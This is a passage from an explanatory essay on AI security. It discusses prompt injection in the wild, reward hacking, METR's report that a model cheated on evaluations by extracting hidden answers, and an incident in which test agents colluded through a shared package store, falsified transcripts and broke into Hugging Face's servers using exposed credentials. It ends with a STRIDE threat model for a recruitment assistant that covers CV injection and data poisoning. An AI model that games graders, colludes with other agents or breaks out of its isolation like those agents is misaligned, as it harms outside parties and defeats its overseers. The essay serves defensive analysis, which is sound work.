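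The researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy. Software for making the buttons is free, and its promoters describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory". To a marketing department, this probably looks like ordinary search engine optimisation, which means adjusting a website to rank higher in search results.

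Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its assistant, Copilot. As with the peer reviewers, trying takes so little effort that companies may keep doing it even if the prompts seldom work.

These buttons also get around methods that mark untrusted text so that a model can treat it differently. The company's words arrive in the user's own prompt, so the software would mark them as the user's. A defence that relies on the source of a text has to account for text that one person writes and another sends.

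### Why a low base rate is only partly reassuring

Most people who write web pages, emails and reviews are not trying to manipulate a model. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the public archive Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. In their full collection, which also included results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. About 1,500 injections were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the injections worked at most 8% of the time.

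That is far from the 80% in ICML's tests. ICML's instruction was to include two harmless phrases in a review the model was already writing, whereas many of the web injections were blunt orders to abandon the task. This difference may explain much of the gap, and an attacker can choose the more effective kind. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections that avoid them.

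Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers have published. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's explanation fits the condition above. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and hijacked systems often failed to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers can now gain more because systems are more capable, and automation reduces the effort an attack takes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling.

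Injections are rare, which is a good argument against treating every author as a suspect. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest pages, it will raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real one. An operator who blocked every flagged page would mostly be blocking honest people. Even when Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for specific phrases, they confirmed fewer than half of the 27,860 passages that matched. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

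The argument is a much weaker reason to ignore attackers. Agents don't read pages at random, and someone who wants to influence advice about accounting software will put the injection on a page about it, so an agent asked for such advice runs a much higher risk than one in 124,000. The rate also reflects what people could gain when they wrote the pages. Nobody filled an attic with books before schools counted them, so a survey of attics at that time would have found no fraud. The honest majority also gives little protection against data poisoning, because the attacker needs about 250 documents regardless of how many billions of others there are.

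### When screening by source is enough

An operator can avoid much of this trouble by letting a system read only approved sources. This works if the operator knows who writes them and can verify where each text came from, and if the writers have little to gain or much to lose by manipulating the system. A hospital might let a model answer questions from a manual that its own pharmacists write. The pharmacists could sabotage the manual, but they have no obvious motive, and their names are on the changes. The error rate measured in ordinary tests is then a reasonable guide to safety, provided the hospital could tolerate the damage a rare dishonest employee might do.

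An approved source may also carry other people's words. Microsoft points out that many of the sites with suspicious buttons also have comment sections, and an assistant that treats the site as trusted might treat the comments the same way. In the Common Crawl search, 17.6% of the injections were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. Email has the same weakness, since a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. Software that screens by source therefore has to check the source of each passage, but it can often identify only the site or account that delivered the whole page.

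Site operators introduced the other 80.6% themselves, so a list of reputable sites would not necessarily have excluded them. The 31 companies in Microsoft's report were also legitimate businesses, and a reasonable person might have approved many of their websites. Whether to trust a source depends on the question as well as the author. An agent can safely take a hotel's check-in time from the hotel's website, because the hotel gains nothing by misstating it, but the agent should look elsewhere to find out whether the hotel is the best in town.

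## When the pressure comes from training or from the AI system itself

A hotel that overstates its quality has an obvious motive, and an operator who knows the motive can discount the claim. But AI systems also get round checks when no outsider has anything to gain. A coding model might pass a test by copying the expected answers from a file instead of solving the problem, even though nobody planted an instruction to do so. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether thinking like an attacker helps in such cases.

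### Selection without an attacker

Yudkowsky's argument in the MIRI dialogue, that optimisation matters more than the adversary, also applies to training. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents, a model attempts a task many times and a program called a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks for something the developers didn't intend, training strengthens that behaviour too, and the result is reward hacking.

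A simplified calculation gives an idea of how fast this can happen. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a set of programming problems succeed 20% of the time. In one attempt in 1,000 it tries a trick instead, such as copying the expected answers, and the trick always gets full marks. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its average score, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. After n rounds, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts is

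(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.2)ⁿ

The ratio grows fivefold each round, so the trick accounts for 38% of attempts after four rounds and 94% after six. A developer who read 100 attempts before training began would have had a 90% chance of not seeing the trick. Real training procedures are more complicated and may be much slower, but they also favour whatever scores best.

The procedure in this example has no aims and uses no information about how the grader works. It can only strengthen a trick that the model has already tried, whereas a human attacker can read the grader's code and work out a new one. This limitation matters less when the model can read code itself.

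Yudkowsky concludes that designers should not rely on guesses about what a search will find. He recalls discussing an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. When the other person said they thought rapid improvement was unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess the speed, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it. He also argues that designers shouldn't run any search that would do harm if it found something, however confident they are that it will find nothing.

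### Why training may not be an adversary

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks machine learning is too unusual for intuitions from another field to help much. For example, swapping nearby layers of a language model does little harm to its performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it useless or create a serious vulnerability.

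Pope's main argument is that attackers change their methods to defeat a defence, but a training algorithm won't change itself to defeat a training technique. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will therefore soon block almost none, while he considers a technique that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time to be close to a full solution. Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but he notes that the hostile effort comes from the users, and that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards ways of breaking its own rules.

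Pope also doubts that a system has to withstand every possible input. Pain or starvation could make anyone behave badly, but that doesn't make everyone untrustworthy. He would instead judge a system by whether it moves towards or away from situations that would corrupt it. He concedes that a badly misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, would be an adversary, but he argues that this possibility does not make current work on training adversarial. Both he and Yudkowsky want to avoid creating such a system, but they disagree about how hard that is.

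The figure of 99% can mean two things. If a detector catches the trick in the example above 99 times out of 100, and the grader gives those attempts no marks, the trick's average score falls to 0.01. That is well below the 0.2 for honest work, so training removes the trick and Pope's argument holds. But if the trick comes in 100 equally common versions, and the detector always catches 99 of them and always misses the last, the missed version still gets full marks.

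| Rounds of training | Attempts that use a trick, no detector | Attempts that use a trick, detector misses one version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 94% | 14% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 80% |

The detector delays the trick by about three rounds. The training algorithm follows the same rules throughout, so Pope is right that it doesn't adapt. But the model's behaviour shifts to whatever the detector misses, and the effect on the developer is much like facing an adaptive attacker.

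### Whether a warning needs a working demonstration

Another complaint is that security culture rewards people for predicting failure. The pseudonymous writer lc described the problem in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). Nobody notices when a company avoids a ransomware attack. People remember warnings that came true and forget the rest, so a researcher can build a reputation by listing everything that might go wrong. Predictions of disaster also help raise security salaries. And inexperienced hackers keep designing attacks that almost work, because they forget that the defenders may have thought of them too. lc compares them to chess players who see threats that aren't on the board.

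The title contains the security industry's remedy, a rude slogan meaning that critics should produce a proof of concept or leave. Critics get no credit for pointing out a flaw until they have made an attack work, preferably on a real product but at least on a toy program.

lc illustrates the benefit with an imagined 1980s conversation between a critic and the developer of fingerd, a network service written in the programming language C. The critic warns that C makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident. Without a demonstration, the two guess that an attacker would overwrite the program's code, so they agree to make the code read-only, which doesn't stop the real attack. In a second version, the critic spends eight weeks building a working example and discovers that the guess was wrong. An overlong password can overwrite the address from which the program will continue, which lets an attacker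 run code hidden in the password. The two then agree to stop the computer from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds the password.

lc admits that attackers would eventually get round this defence as well. Someone with the security mindset would have changed the language or the compiler so that nobody could corrupt memory in the first place. A demonstration can correct people's picture of an attack and still leave them blocking attacks one at a time.

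In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar demand of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI will kill everyone. The three object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the argument, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world.

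How much evidence to ask for depends on the claim. Someone who says a product has a particular flaw should be able to demonstrate it. But if a developer claims a product has no serious flaws, a sceptic doesn't have to find one before doubting it. Waiting for a demonstration can also leave too little time to prepare. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored the number 15. A later reviewer of lc's post notes that nobody should want a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence, and suggests that people with arguments but no demonstration should admit they are unsure.

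### What each view predicts

Yudkowsky's and Pope's positions lead to different expectations, though neither made a forecast that one experiment could settle. If selection is what matters, models trained to score well should exploit flaws in the scoring even when no user is hostile, and more capable models should find more of them. If the danger comes mainly from hostile users, a model with honest instructions should mostly follow them. Larger models should do so more reliably, because Pope says models generally become more robust as they grow. By lc's standard, neither side deserves much credit until someone has a working example.

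### A model that cheated on its tests

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure the model's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

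METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its provisional submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

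| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts the test. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead looked at other benchmark scores and the general trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

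This result fits Yudkowsky's view better than Pope's, since the cheating involved no hostile user and the model was among the most capable available. But METR measured only the model's behaviour, so the figures don't prove that training caused the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

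METR found it partly reassuring that the models misbehaved openly, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also notice more serious problems, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Giving good results so little credit comes close to the habit lc complains about, but there is a sound reason for it here. A developer who penalises a model for admitting in its written reasoning that it is cheating may teach it to stop admitting it. The reasoning then works like the detector in the table above, and training favours whatever the detector misses. METR praises OpenAI for not training models in this way, but says that confirming whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

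### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to one another.

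The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability and instructs it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, using only that vulnerability. This assumes that every program can be exploited that way, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% can't be, which they did not intend. OpenAI also assumed that the agents would work in isolation, but they all downloaded software packages from one internal store, which was not built to isolate its users from one another.

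OpenAI already had some warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package store, where they were also leaving each other messages. The store broke down under heavy use on 4 July. OpenAI paused several evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon new agents were exchanging messages again. They didn't need administrator access, since any agent that could install packages could leave a message. OpenAI had blocked one attack but still relied on the store to keep agents apart, much like the programmers Yudkowsky accuses of ordinary paranoia.

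Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the vulnerability. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

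The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small experiments. Agents also searched for information about the grader, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day.

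### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators inferred the agents' motives mainly from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Of these agents, 97 were looking for information about the grader or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

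Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. A few showed some restraint. For example, when one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

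The pursuit of a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may be part of the reason.

The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although about 95% of the agents ran on the other, an unreleased research model. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

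### How the evidence bears on the dispute

The incident is hard to reconcile with Pope's view that hostile effort comes from users, not the model, because no user asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. Pope's own test was whether a system moves towards or away from situations that would corrupt it, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

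Wijk and colleagues did not refute Pope's claim that training itself is not an adversary, because they did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If those messages helped the agents score better, training would have encouraged more of them, but nobody has demonstrated this. Pope could also reply that the agents were misaligned and therefore count as the adversaries he conceded were possible. His argument would then be consistent but less useful to a developer. If security precautions are appropriate only once a misaligned system exists, the developer has to know when that is, and may not find out until the first test of a new model.

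The attack also meets lc's demand for a working example of at least one danger. It shows that agents trying to pass a test can break out of their isolation and harm an outside company. It doesn't establish that AI systems pursue power for its own sake, or that they systematically hide from the people in charge of them. The agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by humans.

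Given lc's warning about memorable failures, it also matters how many agents did nothing wrong. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, but many of the others may have had solvable tasks or never come across the board, so their behaviour is limited evidence of restraint. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

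### Which methods suit which kind of flaw

Some flaws occur by chance. An agent may occasionally misread a date and book the wrong flight, at much the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. Ordinary testing works well for such mistakes. Developers can try the agent on a random sample of real tasks, introduce faults into its tools, log its failures and repeat the tests after each repair. ExploitGym's impossible tasks were also accidental. The usual precaution would be to solve every task once before including it, but that is harder here than in most tests because it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

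A model exploits the flaws it finds during training more often as training continues, so a failure rate measured at the start soon goes out of date. These flaws let the model score well without doing the intended task, so the grader is the part to protect. Developers can ask a red team, people assigned to attack their own organisation's system, to get full marks without doing the work. They can store the answers and the grader's code where the model can't reach them. They can also keep a second measure of success out of training. If the training score keeps rising while the second measure stays flat, the model has probably found a way to raise its score without getting better at the task.

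Software testers already use a similar kind of selection in a technique called fuzzing. The fuzzer generates many inputs, keeps the ones that make the software being tested do something new, and varies them further. Fuzzers find serious vulnerabilities without any hostile intent.

Flaws are hardest to test for when the AI system itself is looking for them and can work out who checks its behaviour and how. Such a system may behave well only when it expects a check, so a low failure rate in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. An organisation can use the methods it would use against a dishonest employee. It can limit each agent to the access its task requires, enforce the separation between agents with technical controls, and store records where the agents can't change them. A second copy of a model is a poor choice to review the first, for the same reason that an accounts department doesn't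 let people audit their own expenses.

The agents in the July incident only partly fit this description. They planned in detail around an automated grader, though they were wrong about how it worked, and they paid much less attention to human overseers.

A log entry showing that an agent opened a forbidden file isn't enough to identify which kind of flaw is responsible, but repeating the task under controlled conditions may help. If the agent leaves the file alone when the task is solvable, the impossible task was probably the cause. If it leaves the file alone only when the prompt mentions monitoring, it is taking its overseers into account.

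The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after serious incidents, METR wants outside researchers to try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause. This could take weeks or months. For the July attack, such an investigation would help establish whether repairing ExploitGym's impossible tasks would be enough, or whether the same agents would also try to cheat on tasks that were difficult but possible.

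## Building a threat model for an AI system, step by step

Teams do threat modelling while the system is still easy to change, rather than waiting for an incident and working back from the damage to its cause. One invented system is enough to show the process from start to finish.

Suppose an engineering firm with 400 employees uses a recruitment assistant, a larger version of the CV-scoring tool in David C's example of prompt injection. The assistant reads each CV and gives it a score out of 10, with a few sentences explaining why. It checks staff records to see whether the candidate has worked at the firm before. It then emails an invitation to anyone who scores 8 or more and a rejection to everyone else. The firm receives about 2,000 applications a year, and every January it retrains the assistant on old CVs and the recruiters' final decisions.

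### What to protect, and where the data goes

The staff records are the firm's most sensitive asset because they contain salaries, appraisals and home addresses. The firm also holds candidates' CVs and contact details. The scores need to reflect merit, so that the firm hires well and treats people fairly. Candidates trust messages from the firm's email address, so the address would be useful to a fraudster. The assistant also has to keep working in the days before a deadline, at a cost the firm can afford.

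A data flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (mostly people), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows between them. Here the external entities are candidates and recruiters. The processes are the careers website and the assistant, and the data stores are the staff records and an archive of old applications. Eight flows connect them.

| Flow | What it carries | Trust boundary |
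|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate to website | A CV in PDF form, a name and an email address | Between the public and the firm |
| 2. Website to assistant | The text of the CV, added to the firm's instructions in the prompt | Inside the prompt, where nothing enforces it |
| 3. Assistant to staff records | A name to look up | Between the model's output and a private database |
| 4. Staff records to assistant | The whole record for that name | None |
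| 5. Assistant to recruiter | A score and reasons | Between the model's output and a person who acts on it |
| 6. Assistant to candidate | An invitation or a rejection | Between the firm and the public |
| 7. Recruiter to archive | The CV and the final decision | None |
| 8. Archive to assistant | Old CVs and decisions, for retraining | Between candidates' text and the model's training |

Flow 4 could cause harm even though the firm owns both ends of it, because the staff record enters the same prompt as a stranger's CV and the program that reads both can send email.

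### One threat for each letter of STRIDE

The diagram answers the first of Shostack's four questions. The second is what can go wrong. Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat, is a widely used method for answering it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) breaks the method into four steps. The analysts draw the diagram and write down their assumptions, match each element to the kinds of threat that can affect it, use checklists to find specific threats, and document them.

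External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six. The team therefore has 2 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 46 combinations of element and threat to examine for the recruitment assistant. Assumptions shorten the list. If the team assumes that the website encrypts its connections, it can ignore eavesdropping on CVs in transit, provided that somebody checks the assumption.

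| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | Someone applies in a rival's name with a terrible CV |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An employee edits a friend's application in the archive |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A recruiter overrules a score to help a relative, then blames the assistant, and no log shows otherwise |
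| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | A rejection email includes details from the record of an employee with the same name |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | Someone uploads thousands of 400-page CVs on the last day |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access to protected resources | A malformed PDF exploits a bug in the website and runs the attacker's code |

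Most of these threats and their remedies are familiar from older software. For example, the website can ask candidates to confirm their email addresses and can refuse very long files. The exercise is still useful, because a firm that worried only about its language model could easily overlook the PDF reader.

### What STRIDE misses or strains to express

A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV doesn't fit neatly into any STRIDE category. They give their real name, upload a file that the website invites them to upload, and alter nobody else's data. An analyst could call it elevation of privilege, because the candidate now decides their own score, or tampering, because the prompt no longer has the effect the recruiters intended. But analysts using STRIDE examine the diagram one element at a time, while the CV does damage only in combination with the instructions around it. STRIDE's categories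 are therefore less likely to lead analysts to the idea of prompt injection if they don't already know about it.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in a real product. A small German company uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports, so its system is similar to the recruitment assistant. The researchers analysed it with three methods designed or adapted for AI, then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for applications that use language models. One of the ten did not apply. The method built on STRIDE found three of the other nine and missed prompt injection. It did include "evasion" attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change a model's behaviour, but the researchers matched threats to the list conservatively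 and did not count these as prompt injection. The other two methods found the same three risks and prompt injection. None of the methods found supply-chain risks, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model more power than it needs), leaks of the developer's instructions, or misinformation.

Poisoned training data is easier to express in STRIDE. Changing old decisions in the archive is tampering, and the STRIDE-based method did find poisoning. But a patient attacker doesn't have to break into the archive. A recruitment agency could put the same unusual phrase, such as "trained in the Brookfield method", in the CVs of its strongest candidates for a year. The firm would hire many of them, and the retrained assistant might learn that the phrase predicts success. The agency could then add it to the CVs of weak candidates. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues,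 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the conditions were very different. A data flow diagram shows where data goes but not when, so someone looking at flows 1 and 8 might not notice that the same text passes along both, months apart.

The assistant could also do harm without an attacker. If recruiters used to reject people who had spent several years raising children, an assistant retrained on their decisions may reject every such applicant. All six STRIDE categories describe something a person does or gets away with, so none of them prompts the team to consider this harm. The team needs to add a question, such as "What might the assistant do wrong if every user behaved honestly?"

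Finally, a STRIDE analysis lists threats as present or absent, but an attack on a language model may work only some of the time, because the model's output varies. It may give the same CV a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday. Suppose a hidden instruction works on only 5% of attempts. A team that tries it three times will probably see it fail every time, but an attacker who applies 20 times under different names has a 64% chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. Each threat model entry should therefore include an estimated success rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

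### Two threats written out in full

A one-line entry such as "prompt injection in a CV" doesn't give a team enough information to choose a defence, because a job candidate and a thief could both use the technique, and they differ in what they want, know and can do.

| | Threat A: a better score | Threat B: stolen staff records |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A candidate with a weak CV | A fraudster who wants to impersonate employees |
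| Goal | An interview | Salaries and home addresses |
| Knowledge | Suspects that the firm uses AI, and can rehearse on a public chatbot | Has employees' names from a networking website, and guesses that the assistant checks for former staff |
| Abilities | Can upload a CV, perhaps twice, under their own name | Can apply many times under invented names |
| Feedback | An invitation or a rejection | The full text of every email the assistant sends |
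| Method | White text on a white background asks for a 10 | Hidden text asks the assistant to look up an employee and include the record in its reply |
| Harm | A wasted interview, and an honest candidate who loses a place | A breach of the privacy of up to 400 people |

The team must now rank the two threats. Suppose 20 candidates a year try threat A, half of them succeed, and each success wastes £100 of interview time, for an expected loss of £1,000 a year. Suppose also that a fraudster tries threat B once every five years, with the 64% chance of success calculated above, and that a breach costs the firm £100,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.64 × £100,000, or £12,800 a year. Threat B therefore ranks first, although the firm would see a hundred attempts at threat A for each attempt at B. All these figures are guesses, but if the others stayed the same, the order would change only if a breach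 cost less than about £8,000. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the honest candidate in threat A, which doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

Threat rankings made for other systems may not apply to this one. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, uses a standard severity scale to score attacks that waste a model's tokens. It scores such an attack higher in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges. An attacker needs none to reach the recruitment assistant either, since anybody can upload a CV.

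Considering risk early may also help. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of analysing threats in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, and described the attacks in more detail. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

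### Choosing a response and testing it

For threat B, the firm removes the cause. Recruiters need to know only whether a candidate has worked there before, so the firm removes the assistant's access to the records and has a small conventional program check the name from the web form and pass on a yes or no. The firm also replaces the assistant's freely written emails with two fixed letters. A hidden instruction could in principle still leak the yes or no by asking for an invitation in one case and a rejection in the other, but the firm accepts that risk.

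Part of this is easy to test. A tester logs in with the assistant's own credentials and requests a staff record. The database should refuse every time, however the request is worded, because no language model takes part in the decision. The team can also plant a record for an invented employee with an unusual salary and search all outgoing email for that number. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine their approach. After the change, an honest CV should never cause the assistant to request a staff record, so even one refused request is worth investigating.

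The firm can reduce threat A but not eliminate it, because the assistant has to read CVs to do its job. The firm converts each page to an image and extracts the text from the image, which removes white text and most microscopic text. A recruiter also reads the CV of anyone who scores 8 or more before an invitation goes out. A candidate might still influence the assistant with visible text, but the recruiter would have a chance to notice it.

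Testing this takes more work because the scores vary. Suppose repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of one point, and the team scores a CV 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.3 points. The team could reliably distinguish a shift of a full point from chance but might miss a smaller one. The team should repeat the test on many CVs and let a red team rewrite the hidden text after each failure. Even 300 attempts without a success would show only that the success rate for that text is probably below 1%, and a candidate may think of a different text.

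### What the catalogues and standards add

So far the team has relied on its own imagination and the six STRIDE categories. Several organisations also publish lists of what has gone wrong elsewhere or could go wrong.

In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of security risks for applications that use language models, drawing on thousands of security incidents. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first, sensitive information disclosure is second, and excessive agency is third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition. The recruitment assistant's access to whole staff records was a clear case of excessive agency. The list also includes data and model poisoning and "unbounded consumption", such as the flood of enormous CVs, both of which are already in the firm's threat model.

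Four other entries would be new to the team. Supply chain risks include a malicious update to the program that reads PDFs, which the diagram doesn't show separately. Misinformation would include a qualification the assistant invents when giving its reasons for a score. Hidden context exposure could mean that a candidate obtains the scoring instructions. Improper output handling includes a recruiter's browser running code that the assistant has copied from a CV into its reasons. The remaining entry, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, would matter only if the firm added a search tool that uses numerical representations of old CVs. A team could go through the whole list in an hour, and might well find risks that all three methods in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study missed.

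OWASP has a separate list for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* summarises the new risks as affecting tools, identities, supply chains and memory. For the recruitment assistant, the identity risk depends on whose account it uses to read the staff records. If it uses the head of personnel's account, the database can't distinguish the assistant's queries from the head's own. If the assistant kept notes in memory between applications, one candidate's CV could influence the next candidate's score. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) introduced an Agent Control Standard for securing such systems.

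MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' tactics (what they try to achieve at each stage) and the techniques they use. A team could use it to break threat B into stages: finding employees' names, learning what the assistant can do, getting a malicious CV into the prompt, and receiving the data by email. ATLAS also includes case studies and possible defences. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a field that records how much evidence supports each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. This field could help the team rank threats, since a technique that criminals already use is more urgent than one that has only worked in research.

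ATLAS grows quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the version released that November. Cunningham (2026) reports that a later project added more techniques, defences and case studies, along with a filter for the level of evidence. A threat model from the previous year may therefore need review even if the firm has changed nothing.

MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped attacks to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Outgoing email is a chokepoint for threat B. The stolen record has to leave the firm no matter how the fraudster words the instruction, and the fixed letters block that route.

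The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as TS 104 223, and David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with them. He advises making developers and managers aware of the risk, designing safeguards that don't depend on a language model, making attacks harder, and monitoring the system in use. For the recruitment firm, this advice is most useful for answering Shostack's third question, what to do about the threats. For instance, the person responsible for recruitment has to know that some risk of prompt injection will remain.

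The sources overlap, so a small firm doesn't need to work through each one from the beginning. OWASP's new guide links its ten risks to ATLAS, to frameworks from NIST, and to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Starting with OWASP's list and following the links for the highest-ranked threats is probably enough. Like the checklists in STRIDE, all these catalogues contain only what somebody has already thought of, so the firm wouldn't learn from them that one agency supplies a large share of its applications.

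### Whether threat modelling works

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people apply STRIDE. In the first two years of their study, 41 master's students in 10 teams analysed a publishing system for newspapers, using a 50-page description and Microsoft's checklists. Two experts then judged the results. They used two measures:

precision = correct threats found / all threats reported

recall = correct threats found / all threats that exist

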